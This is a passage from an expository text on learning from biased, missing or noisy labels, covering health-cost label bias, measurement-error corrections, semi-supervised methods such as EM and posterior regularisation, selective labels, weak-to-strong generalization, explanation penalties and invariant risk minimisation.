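Each line fits its own range equally well, but neither 1 nor 3 is the true slope of the curve. A penalty could shrink the slope, but the fitted model would still be a line.

Steinhardt proposes judging a parameter value by how well it predicts in many counterfactual settings (ones that could have occurred), instead of only in the one that supplied the data. Both lines fail this test, because each predicts badly on the other's range. The model in the health example also fails, because if both patients had the same access to care, it would still predict a cost of $8,000 for the second patient, when the true cost would be $10,000. In general, if some counterfactual setting would reveal an aspect of a hidden variable,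 a model must get that aspect right to predict correctly in that setting.

Steinhardt acknowledges that people rarely observe the counterfactual settings, so it is unclear how to train a model to do well in them. The choice of settings matters too. A commenter on his post points out that siblings' eye colours are correlated in a wide range of situations, although neither causes the other. At least one of the settings has to involve an intervention to tell correlation from cause.

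Another commenter objects that a capable learner would notice the poor fit and try a quadratic. That would solve the curve problem, where the model's mistake is visible in the data, but not the health example. There, a need of 5 at $1,600 per unit and a need of 4 at $2,000 per unit both cost $8,000, so telling them apart requires evidence about something other than cost.

### Better labels

The most direct remedy is to use a label closer to the intended answer, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, but the data hospitals already collect often limit the choice. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers a model that predicts diabetes from age, race or ethnicity and body mass index. Its label is whether a doctor has diagnosed the disease, which depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor. The resulting scores underestimate the risk for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic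 patients. Access to care affects diagnoses much as it affects medical bills, even though a diagnosis seems much closer to the intended target.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels before training the full model. In the health-cost case, the researchers took a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. They measured how well a model can learn each label from each racial group, and used the results to choose among total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that samples this small were enough to find the least biased of these labels. The method still depends on someone proposing a suitable label.

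A label can measure the right kind of thing and still differ from what the designer wants to know. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that records how ill patients became, when the designer wants to know how ill they would have been without confounders, such as differences in treatment. No record contains that answer, so choosing a better label cannot remove the bias completely. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) also describes "omitted payoffs bias", in which the label leaves out something that the decision-maker cares about. For instance, a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients a health programme could help most.

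### Modelling the measurement error

When better labels are unavailable, a designer can sometimes model how the recorded ones go wrong. Suppose that doctors never diagnose diabetes in a healthy person, but diagnose only a share s of the people who have it. Then

P(diabetes) = P(diagnosis) / s

If s is 0.8 in one group and 0.6 in another, a predicted 12% chance of a diagnosis corresponds to a 15% chance of diabetes in the first group and 20% in the second. Dividing by s corrects the prediction, but diagnoses alone are not enough to estimate s. That requires testing a random sample from each group for diabetes. The correction also assumes that s is the same for everyone within a group.

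Statisticians have studied a related problem, errors in the inputs, in more detail. In linear regression, random error in the labels leaves the average least-squares weight unchanged, but random error in an input pulls its weight towards zero. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, review methods for correcting this. For a single input, if X is the true value, U the measurement error and β the true weight, least squares approaches

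γ = β · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

Suppose the true weight of blood pressure is 2, the true values have a variance of 80 and the measurement error has a variance of 20. As the number of patients grows, the least-squares estimate approaches 2 × 80/100 = 1.6. If each patient is measured twice, half the average squared difference between the two readings estimates the error variance. Dividing 1.6 by 80/100 then recovers the true weight.

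Whether to make the correction depends on the purpose. If the clinic will keep using single readings with the same error, 1.6 gives better predictions than 2. A researcher who wants the effect of blood pressure itself needs the corrected value, 2.

A ridge penalty reduces the weight further. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague describe a version that applies the penalty to the corrected weights instead. For the lasso, one correction subtracts the expected contribution of the measurement error from the loss. When there are more features than examples, the resulting objective can have several local minima, so the optimiser may not find the lowest. CoCoLasso replaces the corrected covariance matrix with the nearest one that avoids this problem. Ordinary cross-validation needs a similar correction, because measurement error also distorts the validation score.

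These methods require the variance of the measurement error. Another method, the matrix uncertainty selector, requires only a limit on how large the errors can be. According to Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague, most researchers make no correction even when they know about the error, partly because they lack the extra information. The corrections also assume that the errors average to zero. If a device always reads too low for some patients, a second reading from the same device will also be too low, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

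For systematic errors, Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend building a causal model of what affects the recorded quantity. In the health-cost case, the model would include access to care, even if unmeasured, and show how ethnicity affects access and access affects cost. They caution that many causal models can fit the same data, so choosing among them takes experiments or expert knowledge. If neither settles the choice, an analyst can vary the assumed effect of access and see how much the conclusions change.

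### Asking about a contradictory set of examples

Meek describes how to use a labeller's time efficiently when some labels may be wrong. He defines an invalidation set as a smallest possible training set that still produces a prediction error. His procedure requires a consistent learner, which he defines as one that fits the training labels whenever it can, so that no error comes from a regularisation penalty.

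1. Add a labelled example and retrain.
2. If the classifier contradicts any training label, find an invalidation set among the training examples.
3. Ask the labeller to check the labels in that set and correct any that are wrong.
4. If all the labels are right, add a feature that distinguishes the examples. Then retrain and return to step 2.

Suppose a linear spam filter uses only the number of links in a message. The training set includes a spam message with one link, a legitimate message with two and a spam message with three. No single cut-off separates spam from legitimate mail, but one would exist if any of these three messages were removed. The labeller therefore needs to check only these three, even if the training set contains thousands.

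Meek proves that an invalidation set for a linear classifier never needs more examples than the number of features plus two. The proof uses a geometric theorem: if no flat boundary separates two finite sets of points in d dimensions, then some d + 2 of those points cannot be separated either. For a classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's label, two examples are enough. The bound is less useful for a filter with 10,000 word features, where the set could contain up to 10,002 messages.

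The procedure can find only errors that contradict other labels. If some recipients report a newsletter and others keep it, two nearly identical messages will have different labels, and the procedure may detect the conflict. If everyone reports it, the filter can fit all the labels, and the labeller is never asked about them. The procedure would also accept the health-cost labels, since each one correctly records what the patient's care cost.

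### Whether a loss has to state the goal

All these remedies are meant to bring the training objective closer to the intended answer. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that a loss does not have to express the designer's goal. It affects a network only by changing the network's parameters. Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Similarly, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws. In his view, designers should ask what a sequence of training updates will produce.

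Turner is mainly concerned with advanced AI systems trained by rewards, and he objects to the plan of writing an objective so exact that a highly capable system could safely maximise it. Supervised learning offers some support for his general point. A ridge penalty has the same effect as adding invented examples labelled zero to the training data. Those labels are false, yet they can make the model more accurate on the intended target.

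Turner also imagines an opponent who replies that designers can control a reward much more directly than what a network learns, and that rewarding good behaviour has worked in practice. Turner agrees that, all else equal, it is better to reward good actions and penalise bad ones. For chess, he would simply reward winning. He denies only that the reward must remain a reliable guide in every situation a powerful system might reach.

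The opponent's argument is stronger in ordinary supervised learning. When a prediction differs from the average label for similar cases, moving it towards that average lowers the expected loss. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, training therefore brings predictions close to m(x) regardless of the path the updates took, so a model trained this way on costs will predict costs. Turner's argument is stronger for cases unlike the training examples, where many models with the same training error can give different answers.

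One reader of Turner's post accepts the comparison with a chisel but thinks it makes the problem harder, because it implies that designers have even less control over the resulting system. The disagreement depends on how well researchers can predict what a given sequence of updates will produce. Turner thinks they can make useful progress on predicting this, but he doubts that a precise theory will arrive in time.

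## What unlabelled data can and cannot add

When labels are scarce or unreliable, a designer often has many inputs with no label. A hospital holds records of patients who were never tested for diabetes, and a mail provider stores messages that nobody reviewed. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Because the unlabelled inputs come without answers, right or wrong, they help only if the distribution of the inputs is related to their answers.

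Many classifiers, including the word-weight spam filter, model only p(y | x; θ), the probability of each label given the input. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) point out in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* that the likelihood of such a model does not depend on unlabelled data. Ten million extra unlabelled messages would show how often each kind of message arrives, but every θ would fit them equally well. To learn from them, the designer has to add an assumption that links the distribution of inputs to θ. In *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, Seeger (2009) describes one family of methods that do this as input-dependent regularisation, in which the prior belief about the classifier depends on how the inputs are distributed.

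### Assumptions about where answers change

The smoothness assumption is that inputs close together usually have the same answer. The cluster assumption is that inputs form groups with mostly one answer each, so the boundary between answers should run through regions with few inputs. The manifold assumption is that inputs with many measurements often lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Photographs of a face have thousands of pixels, but if only the head turns, they all lie along a single curve. A frontal view and a profile differ in most pixels, but a series of small turns connects them, so distance along the curve is a better guide to identity than distance between pixels.

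Label propagation, which Zhu and Ghahramani proposed in 2002, turns smoothness into a penalty. It gives each pair of inputs a similarity wᵢⱼ and chooses scores f that minimise

Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

while the labelled inputs keep their labels. Take four messages in a row, where the first is legitimate (0), the last is spam (1) and the middle two have no label. If the similarities between neighbours are 1, 0.1 and 1, the middle messages get scores of 0.08 and 0.92. The unlabelled messages show where the gap lies, and the two labels settle which side of it is spam.

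These assumptions can be true for one purpose and false for another. If a company's mail falls into clear English and French groups, the cluster assumption suits a designer who wants to sort mail by language. It would mislead a designer who wants to filter spam, if spam and legitimate mail appear in both languages. Neither designer can tell from the unlabelled messages whether the clusters fit their purpose.

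### Four objectives with an unlabelled term

Most semi-supervised methods add a term U, averaged over the unlabelled inputs, to the average loss on the labelled examples:

J(θ) = (1/l) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + (λ/u) Σ U(xⱼ; θ)

Here l is the number of labelled examples and u the number of unlabelled ones. The added term is a penalty with its own weight λ. Like the squared-weight penalty, it does not use the labels, but it depends on the model's behaviour on particular inputs rather than on the size of its parameters.

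| Method | Unlabelled term U for one input x | What the term rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation–maximisation | −log Σ_y p(x, y; θ) | A good description of the inputs |
| Entropy minimisation | −Σ_y p(y given x) log p(y given x) | Confident predictions |
| Pseudo-labelling | −log p(ŷ given x), where ŷ is the model's own best guess | Agreement with earlier guesses |
| Consistency training | Distance between the predictions for two versions of x | The same answer for both versions |

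The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates two steps and needs a model of the inputs as well as the labels. In the EM row, the loss on a labelled example is also −log p(x, y; θ).

1. In the E-step, use the current parameters to compute q(y), the probability of each possible label, for every unlabelled input.
2. In the M-step, refit the model as if each unlabelled input were several fractional examples, one per label, weighted by q(y).

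If the model thinks a message is 80% likely to be spam, the M-step counts it as 0.8 of a spam message and 0.2 of a legitimate one. The likelihood of the data never falls, and a short argument shows why. For one unlabelled input, define

F(q, θ) = log p(x; θ) − KL(q ‖ p(y | x; θ))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. The E-step makes it zero, so F equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then chooses θ to maximise F, and because the log-likelihood is never below F, the log-likelihood cannot decrease.

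Whether a higher likelihood also means higher accuracy depends on the data. McCallum and Mitchell used EM to classify text documents with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. They call this an extremely simplistic representation of writing. For some kinds of text, the model's likelihood nevertheless correlates strongly with its accuracy, and EM should help in those cases.

Entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio introduced in 2004, does not need a model of the inputs. Suppose a classifier computes a score z and converts it into a probability p of spam. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so reducing the entropy pushes every score further from zero. The push is zero at p = 0.5, largest at about 0.82 and negligible near 1. In a group of similar messages, this tends to move the boundary out of the group and into the nearest gap, whether or not the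 classifier's initial predictions were correct.

Pseudo-labelling rounds the model's prediction to the more likely label and trains on it as if it were a true label. If the model trained on its own unrounded probabilities, the gradient of the loss would be zero and the model would not change. Because rounding can turn an uncertain wrong prediction into a confident label, most versions use only predictions whose probability exceeds some threshold.

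Consistency training relies on changes that the designer believes do not affect the correct label. FixMatch, which Sohn and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines it with pseudo-labelling. The network classifies a lightly altered copy of a picture. If it gives one class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the label for a heavily altered copy of the same picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40. Gains of this size are possible when pictures of the same class cluster together and the designer knows which alterations preserve the class. Consistency training with handwritten digits turned upside down would teach a network that a 6 and a 9 are the same digit.

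The two versions can also be two sources of information about the same case, such as the text of a web page and the text of links that point to it. Ganchev and colleagues train a model on each source and penalise disagreement between their predictions, p₁ and p₂, by an amount proportional to

−log Σ_y √(p₁(y) p₂(y))

If one model gives a page a 90% chance of belonging to some class and the other gives it 60%, the penalty is 0.067 and the compromise prediction is 79%. The penalty is zero whenever the models agree, even if both are wrong.

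### How the labelled share changes the solution

With EM, adding unlabelled data strengthens the effect of the penalty, whereas more data normally weaken it. Ordinary likelihood counts every example once, so the implied weight λ in the objective above is u/l. With 100 labelled messages and 9,900 unlabelled ones, λ is 99.

Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, analysed why adding unlabelled data sometimes makes a classifier worse. If a share η of the examples has labels, then as the data grow, the fit approaches the θ that maximises

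η E[log p(x, y; θ)] + (1 − η) E[log p(x; θ)]

Because p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y | x), this equals E[log p(x; θ)] + η E[log p(y | x; θ)]. The fit to the labels therefore counts for less as the labelled share η falls. If some θ reproduces the true distribution of inputs and labels, it maximises both terms, and η does not affect where training ends up. Unlabelled data then only reduce the random error. If the model is misspecified, the two terms usually have different maxima, and the solution moves towards the maximum of the first term as η falls. Cozman and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the resulting change in bias.

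A simple example has three equal groups of points on a line, with class A at 0 and 6 and class B at 10. The model has one centre per class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer centre. Training minimises the average squared distance from points to centres, using the centre of its own class for a labelled point and the nearer centre for an unlabelled point.

With labels on every point, the centres are 3 and 10. The boundary is at 6.5, so accuracy is 100%. When some points have no label, training can put the unlabelled points at 6 with either class. Keeping them with A costs 6.00 at any labelled share. Moving them to B gives a cost of

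[36η/(1 + η) + 16(1 − η)/(2 − η)] / 3

| Labelled share | Cost with A | Cost with B | Centres at the minimum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.00 | 6.22 | 3.0 and 10.0 | 100% |
| 60% | 6.00 | 6.02 | 3.0 and 10.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 6.00 | 5.78 | 2.0 and 8.7 | 67% |
| 10% | 6.00 | 3.62 | 0.5 and 8.1 | 67% |

The losses are equal when the labelled share η is 10/17, about 59%. Below that share, the model that minimises the loss assigns the whole group at 6 to class B, including the points that were correctly labelled in the training set. Every label is correct and the data are unlimited, so neither label error nor overfitting causes this misclassification. A model with two centres for class A would fit all the points exactly at any labelled share above zero.

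A designer who has to keep the simple model can choose a weight λ for the unlabelled term instead of accepting u/l. Here, any λ below 0.7, the value of u/l when 59% of the data are labelled, keeps the right solution. Liang and colleagues analyse a close relative of this trade-off, in which the loss comes from p(y | x) and the penalty from a joint model of inputs and labels. In their formula for the best weight, the numerator becomes the extra information that the inputs carry about the parameters, and the denominator becomes the squared size of the misspecification. The weight should therefore be high when the model of the inputs is nearly right and low when it is badly wrong. The designer rarely knows how wrong the model is, and when labels are scarce, there is little labelled data for choosing the weight by cross-validation.

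### Rising likelihood and falling accuracy

A good starting point does not necessarily protect against this problem. In the example, suppose EM starts from the correct centres, 3 and 10, and then runs on the unlabelled points alone. It treats each class as a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and considers both classes equally common. At the start, the model gives the points at 6 a 97% probability of belonging to class A. The remaining 3% pulls the centre of B slightly towards them, which makes B a little more plausible in the next round. After successive rounds the probability is 95%, 92%, 89%, 80% and just under 50%, at which point accuracy drops to 67%. The likelihood rises in every round. (With hard assignment, the algorithm would stay at 3 and 10, because 6 is nearer to 3. It would keep the right answers only by failing to find the lowest cost.)

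In *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, Liang and Klein (2008) ran this kind of test on real language. They used *Wall Street Journal* sentences with grammar annotated by linguists, and three models: one that assigns a part of speech to each word, one that groups words into phrases, and one that links each word to the word it depends on. For each model, they first computed the best parameters from these annotations, then hid the annotations and continued with EM. In all three cases, the likelihood rose and the accuracy fell.

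EM's objective depends only on the distribution of the sentences, while accuracy depends on their grammatical structure, which the unlabelled data doesn't include. EM's first round reinforces the starting model's systematic mistakes. If that model labels too many words as adjectives, the E-step counts those words as adjectives and the M-step makes adjectives even more likely.

Liang and Klein studied the later changes by fitting a second model to the differences between successive rounds of predictions. They found that EM was mostly making the hidden structure more regular. The annotators had tagged words that come before another noun, such as "stock-index", sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives. EM tagged more of them as adjectives. It also reused categories that were rarely used. One began with only the symbol "#" and soon filled up with proper nouns such as "Oct." and "Chapter",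 which also come before numbers. The category was useful for predicting the next word, but it no longer meant what the linguists had intended, much like the hidden variable named "need" in the health example.

Liang and Klein separate this fault, which they call approximation error, from three others. Identifiability error arises when different parameters give the inputs the same probability but imply different answers, so even unlimited inputs would not show which parameters are right. Estimation error comes from having too few examples, and optimisation error from a search that stops at a local maximum. More unlabelled data reduce estimation error but cannot remove approximation or identifiability error. In Liang and Klein's experiments with data generated by the models themselves, more data could also reduce optimisation error, and EM sometimes recovered the true parameters without a carefully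 chosen starting point.

### Constraining the hidden labels

A designer often knows something about the hidden answers as a whole without knowing any of them individually. Nearly every sentence contains a verb, for example. Graça, Ganchev and Taskar, in *Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints*, proposed a way to add such knowledge to EM, which later became known as posterior regularisation. The designer defines a set Q of acceptable probability distributions over the hidden labels, and training maximises

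L(θ) − min over q in Q of KL(q ‖ p(y | x; θ))

Here L is the log-likelihood of the data. The second term penalises the distance between the model's predictions and the nearest acceptable ones. Because it restricts the predictions directly, it can cover requirements such as "every sentence has a verb", which are hard to express as an ordinary penalty on the parameters.

Only the E-step changes. Instead of using the model's probabilities as they are, it uses the member of Q closest to them. If the constraint sets a limit on the expected value of some count φ(y), the closest distribution has the form

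q(y) ∝ p(y | x; θ) exp(−μ φ(y))

where μ ≥ 0 is just large enough to satisfy the constraint. Take a three-word sentence in which the model gives the words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of being a verb, independently of each other. The expected number of verbs is 0.6. To raise it to 1, the E-step multiplies the odds of each word by the same factor, about 2.08, and the probabilities become 0.19, 0.34 and 0.47. The likeliest verb gains the most probability, and the M-step then learns from these corrected values.

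The same constraint fixes the three-group example if the designer knows that class A makes up two thirds of the points. Even if EM has already settled on the wrong centres, 0 and 8, the constraint forces another third of the points into A. The group at 6 moves because it is much closer to A's centre than the group at 10 is. The next M-step puts the centres at 3 and 10, and accuracy returns to 100% without a label on any individual point. Because the correction comes entirely from the stated share, the wrong centres would have remained if the designer had wrongly believed that A made up one third of the points.

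Graça and colleagues tested the method on word alignment, the task of finding which words in a sentence and its translation correspond. Ordinary EM tends to match a rare word with several unrelated words in the other language. A rare word appears in few sentences, so the model can adapt the word's translation probabilities to them without fitting other sentences much worse. In one English–Spanish pair, EM matched "convivial" with several Spanish words. The researchers tried one constraint that limited each word to at most one partner on average, and another that required the English-to-Spanish and Spanish-to-English models to agree. Both improved the match with human alignments at every training set size, although ordinary EM always reached a higher likelihood.

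In a second application, Ganchev and colleagues transferred grammatical analysis from English to languages with few annotated sentences. They analysed the English half of a set of translated sentences, carried the links between words over to the other language, and required the new parser to keep at least 90% of those links on average. The 10% margin allows for errors in the translation and the English analysis. With 10,000 training sentences, the share of words attached to the right parent was as follows.

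| Method | Bulgarian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| EM without transferred links (best result) | 55.4% | 41.7% |
| Generative parser, links completed at random into full trees | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Generative parser, posterior regularisation | 67.8% | 69.5% |
| Discriminative parser, links completed at random into full trees | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| Discriminative parser, posterior regularisation | 66.9% | 70.6% |

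Most of the improvement over plain EM comes from the English analysis, since even the crude random completion achieves it. The constraint adds another one to three points by letting the parser reject some of the transferred links.

### Labels missing because of past decisions

The examples so far assume that labelled and unlabelled cases are of the same kind, but in many records somebody decided which cases would get a label. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study a common version in medicine, where records list untested patients as healthy. They call it disparate censorship when doctors test some groups less often than others, as with the missed diabetes diagnoses.

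The recorded label is ỹ = y·t, where y is the patient's true condition and t is 1 if a doctor ordered the test and 0 otherwise. The records also show who was tested, so a model can estimate t̂, the probability that a patient with given features from a given group is tested.

Their method is a form of EM.

1. Train a classifier on the tested patients alone, and a second model to predict t̂.
2. In the E-step, set Q to the recorded label for tested patients and to the classifier's own probability for the others.
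3. In the M-step, retrain the classifier so that its predictions ŷ minimise the sum of ℓ(Q, ŷ) + Q·ℓ(ỹ, ŷ·t̂).
4. Repeat the E-step and M-step until the predictions stop changing.

The first part of the sum is pseudo-labelling with unrounded probabilities, which by itself would not change the predictions for untested patients. Chang and Wiens interpret the second part as a penalty, which lowers the prediction for an untested patient, especially when t̂ is high. If the E-step gives a probability of illness of 50%, minimising the sum for that patient alone yields 49% when t̂ is 0.1 and 35% when it is 0.9. The penalty offsets the records' tendency to show more illness where doctors test more. It has no effect at t̂ = 0, because nobody can learn about patients who resemble no tested patient.

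In an idealised example, two kinds of patient each have a true illness rate of 20%, but doctors test 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. A model trained on the recorded labels would predict 18% and 2%. With unlimited data and a flexible classifier, the method would instead predict about 32% and 29%. Both probabilities are too high because the second term counts each confirmed illness again, but the two kinds now rank almost equally. Training only on tested patients would give exactly 20% for both in this ideal case, but with limited data there would be few examples of the kind that doctors seldom test.

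Chang and Wiens evaluated the methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They also measured the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the share of ill patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged. A smaller area means the classifier works more equally for both groups. In simulations where a quarter of patients were tested, the median results over many versions of the disease were as follows.

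| Method | AUC | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels taken as true | 0.657 | Not among the two smallest |
| SELF, which filters out suspicious labels | 0.677 | 0.034 |
| Chang and Wiens | 0.787 | 0.030 |
| Tested patients only | 0.815 | Not among the two smallest |

Training on tested patients typically ranked them better than the new method did, but it was less dependable, with a lowest AUC of 0.623 against the new method's 0.768. It was good enough on its own at high testing rates, but at low rates every method left a large gap.

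The researchers then used the hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 90% of the patients had a blood test, so the researchers treated the records as the truth and simulated biased testing by hiding some results. Their method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the true labels and above the next best method's 0.593. Its gap between groups was 0.105, and three other methods had smaller gaps. One of those, trained on a single racial group, had a gap of 0.082 but an AUC of 0.342, which is worse than guessing.

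These results rely on simulated testing decisions that follow the method's assumptions. The method assumes that group membership affects who gets tested but does not affect who is ill, given the other features. It also assumes that doctors base their decisions only on recorded information. If they test patients who look unwell in ways that nobody records, the untested patients are healthier than their records suggest, and we cannot estimate by how much from the tested patients or by using EM.

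Designers sometimes leave cases unlabelled because judging every one costs too much. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed studying semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that learns by acting and receiving rewards) sees its reward in only some episodes but has to do well in all of them. The agent could learn to predict the reward from the episodes where it sees one and use those predictions in the others. If people choose the episodes that are easy to judge, the predictor faces the same difficulty as the sepsis classifier.

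### Labels from a weaker model

Another way to deal with missing labels is to let a different model supply them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used this as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

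(student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the strong model. A student that reproduced its teacher's answers would recover none of it.

On a set of standard language tasks, with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, plain training on the weak labels recovered about a quarter of the gap at the median. The researchers then added a confidence term to the loss:

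(1 − α)·ℓ(weak label, prediction) + α·ℓ(student's own rounded prediction, prediction)

This is also pseudo-labelling, with α as the weight. When the weak label is 0 and the student's rounded prediction is 1, the two parts together move the prediction towards α. With α at 0.75, the student's answer can remain different from the teacher's, but with α at 0.25, the prediction moves below one half and the two answers match. The added term raised the median recovery to nearly 80%. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, however, plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap.

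The confidence term works when the student's own prediction is better than the label. This was plausible here because GPT-4 had learned a great deal about these tasks from text written by people. Burns and colleagues warned that this text may have made their experiment too easy. They also noted that human mistakes may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4. If the student learns to predict the teacher's errors, its rounded predictions will contain them, and the confidence term will reinforce them.

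These models are now several generations old, and later work has tried to find out what the effect depends on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect does not require a large pre-trained model. Their teacher and student are simple networks in which training adjusts only the last layer, and the student has many more units. The student can outperform its teacher if training stops early, before the student has fitted the teacher's errors. The researchers also prove limits on how much the student can gain.

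*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used no teacher. Its algorithm searches for a logically consistent set of labels, each of which a language model can predict from the others. Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones for checking solutions to school mathematics problems and for judging whether answers to common questions are true. The researchers also tested an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The algorithm did no better than chance, because nothing in the unlabelled poems or the model's earlier training identified that preference as the intended one.

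## Penalties designed to encode the intended meaning

When several models fit the labels equally well, an ordinary penalty selects the one with the smallest weights, which tends to favour large-scale features whether or not they are the intended ones. A designer often knows which features should not matter, such as the background when classifying birds. Several penalties are meant to encode this knowledge, but each needs extra information from the designer, and models that the designer does not want can still satisfy it.

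### Marking what the model should ignore

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise a network for relying on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. They measure reliance by the input gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. The annotator sets Aₙd to 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

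Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The last term is the usual squared-weight penalty.

The earlier bird classifier predicted w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a shape feature of size 1 and a background feature of size 3. The gradient with respect to the background is w₂, so marking the background in every photograph adds a squared penalty on w₂. If this extra penalty is k times as strong as the ordinary one, the background contributes 9/(1 + k) times as much to the prediction as the shape does. The model therefore classifies a waterbird over land correctly only when k is above 8. The training photographs cannot be used to find this threshold, because shape and background always agree in them.

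Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a corner of each picture. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A network trained without annotations got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, while the same architecture reached 96% on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised the test accuracy to about 96%.

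Cross-validation could not have found a good λ₁ for this task, because the held-out training pictures contain the same revealing squares. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the explanation penalty is about as large as the loss on the labels. In their tests, a λ₁ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, though a much larger one reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The rule needs no pictures from the test environment, but the annotations must be correct.

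Annotating examples takes work. In a test with small coloured images that either of two rules could classify, the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Getting it to learn the other rule took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, although 50 were enough when every training batch included them. Some annotations are also hard to write down, since a person who can mark a corner of a picture may not know how to mark one component of a word's numerical representation.

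The penalty also measures reliance only very close to each training input. In the digits test, the shades for neighbouring digits were 25 brightness levels apart. A network whose output was flat around each of the ten shades and changed only between them would incur no penalty and could still read the digit from the square. This does not seem to have happened in the experiment, but the formula permits it. Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the log probability because it worked best in practice. If the penalty used the gradient of the probability itself, a network could escape it by becoming more confident, because with two classes that gradient is about 25 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5 for the same change in score.

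If nobody knows in advance what to mark, the method can run in rounds. The designer trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second network that avoids them, and repeats the process. An expert then chooses among the results. With the grey squares, one round restored normal accuracy, but in the last round some of the networks' predictions depended on the squares again. The annotations may also contribute less than they appear to, since weight decay mattered far more in four of the methods in the 2025 comparison described earlier.

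### Invariant risk minimisation

A designer who cannot say which feature is misleading may still know that it varies from one source of data to another. Arjovsky and colleagues used this idea in 2019 in invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The designer divides the training data into environments, such as photographs from different parks. The model consists of a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a final layer w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e, training solves

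minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best final layer for Φ in every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls a model that meets this condition an invariant predictor. If a feature predicts the label well in one park and badly in another, the best final layer usually weights it differently in each, so Φ has to leave it out.

Searching for the best final layer in every environment at every step would be slow. The practical version, which *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) sets out, multiplies all the model's scores by a number t and checks whether changing t from 1 would lower the loss:

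Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(t·f)/dt at t = 1)²]

The squared slope is zero if the scores are already on the best scale for that environment.

The standard example is a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to classify each digit as below five or not, but a random 25% of the recorded labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of pictures in the first training environment, 80% in the second and only 10% in the target environment. The following figures assume unlimited data and a model that recognises every digit perfectly.

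| Model | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, target | Loss, training | Loss, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, plain training | 85% | 10% | 0.35 | 1.38 |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Probability of 50% for every picture | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

These errors are measured against the labels. The shape model always gives the intended answer, while the model from plain training follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree.

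The plain model's scores are too cautious for the first environment and too confident for the second, so its slopes are −0.058 and +0.058. The shape model's slopes are both zero. But the plain model's squared slopes add up to only 0.0067, while its total loss over the two environments is 0.42 lower than the shape model's. The shape model therefore cannot be the minimum unless λ is above 60.

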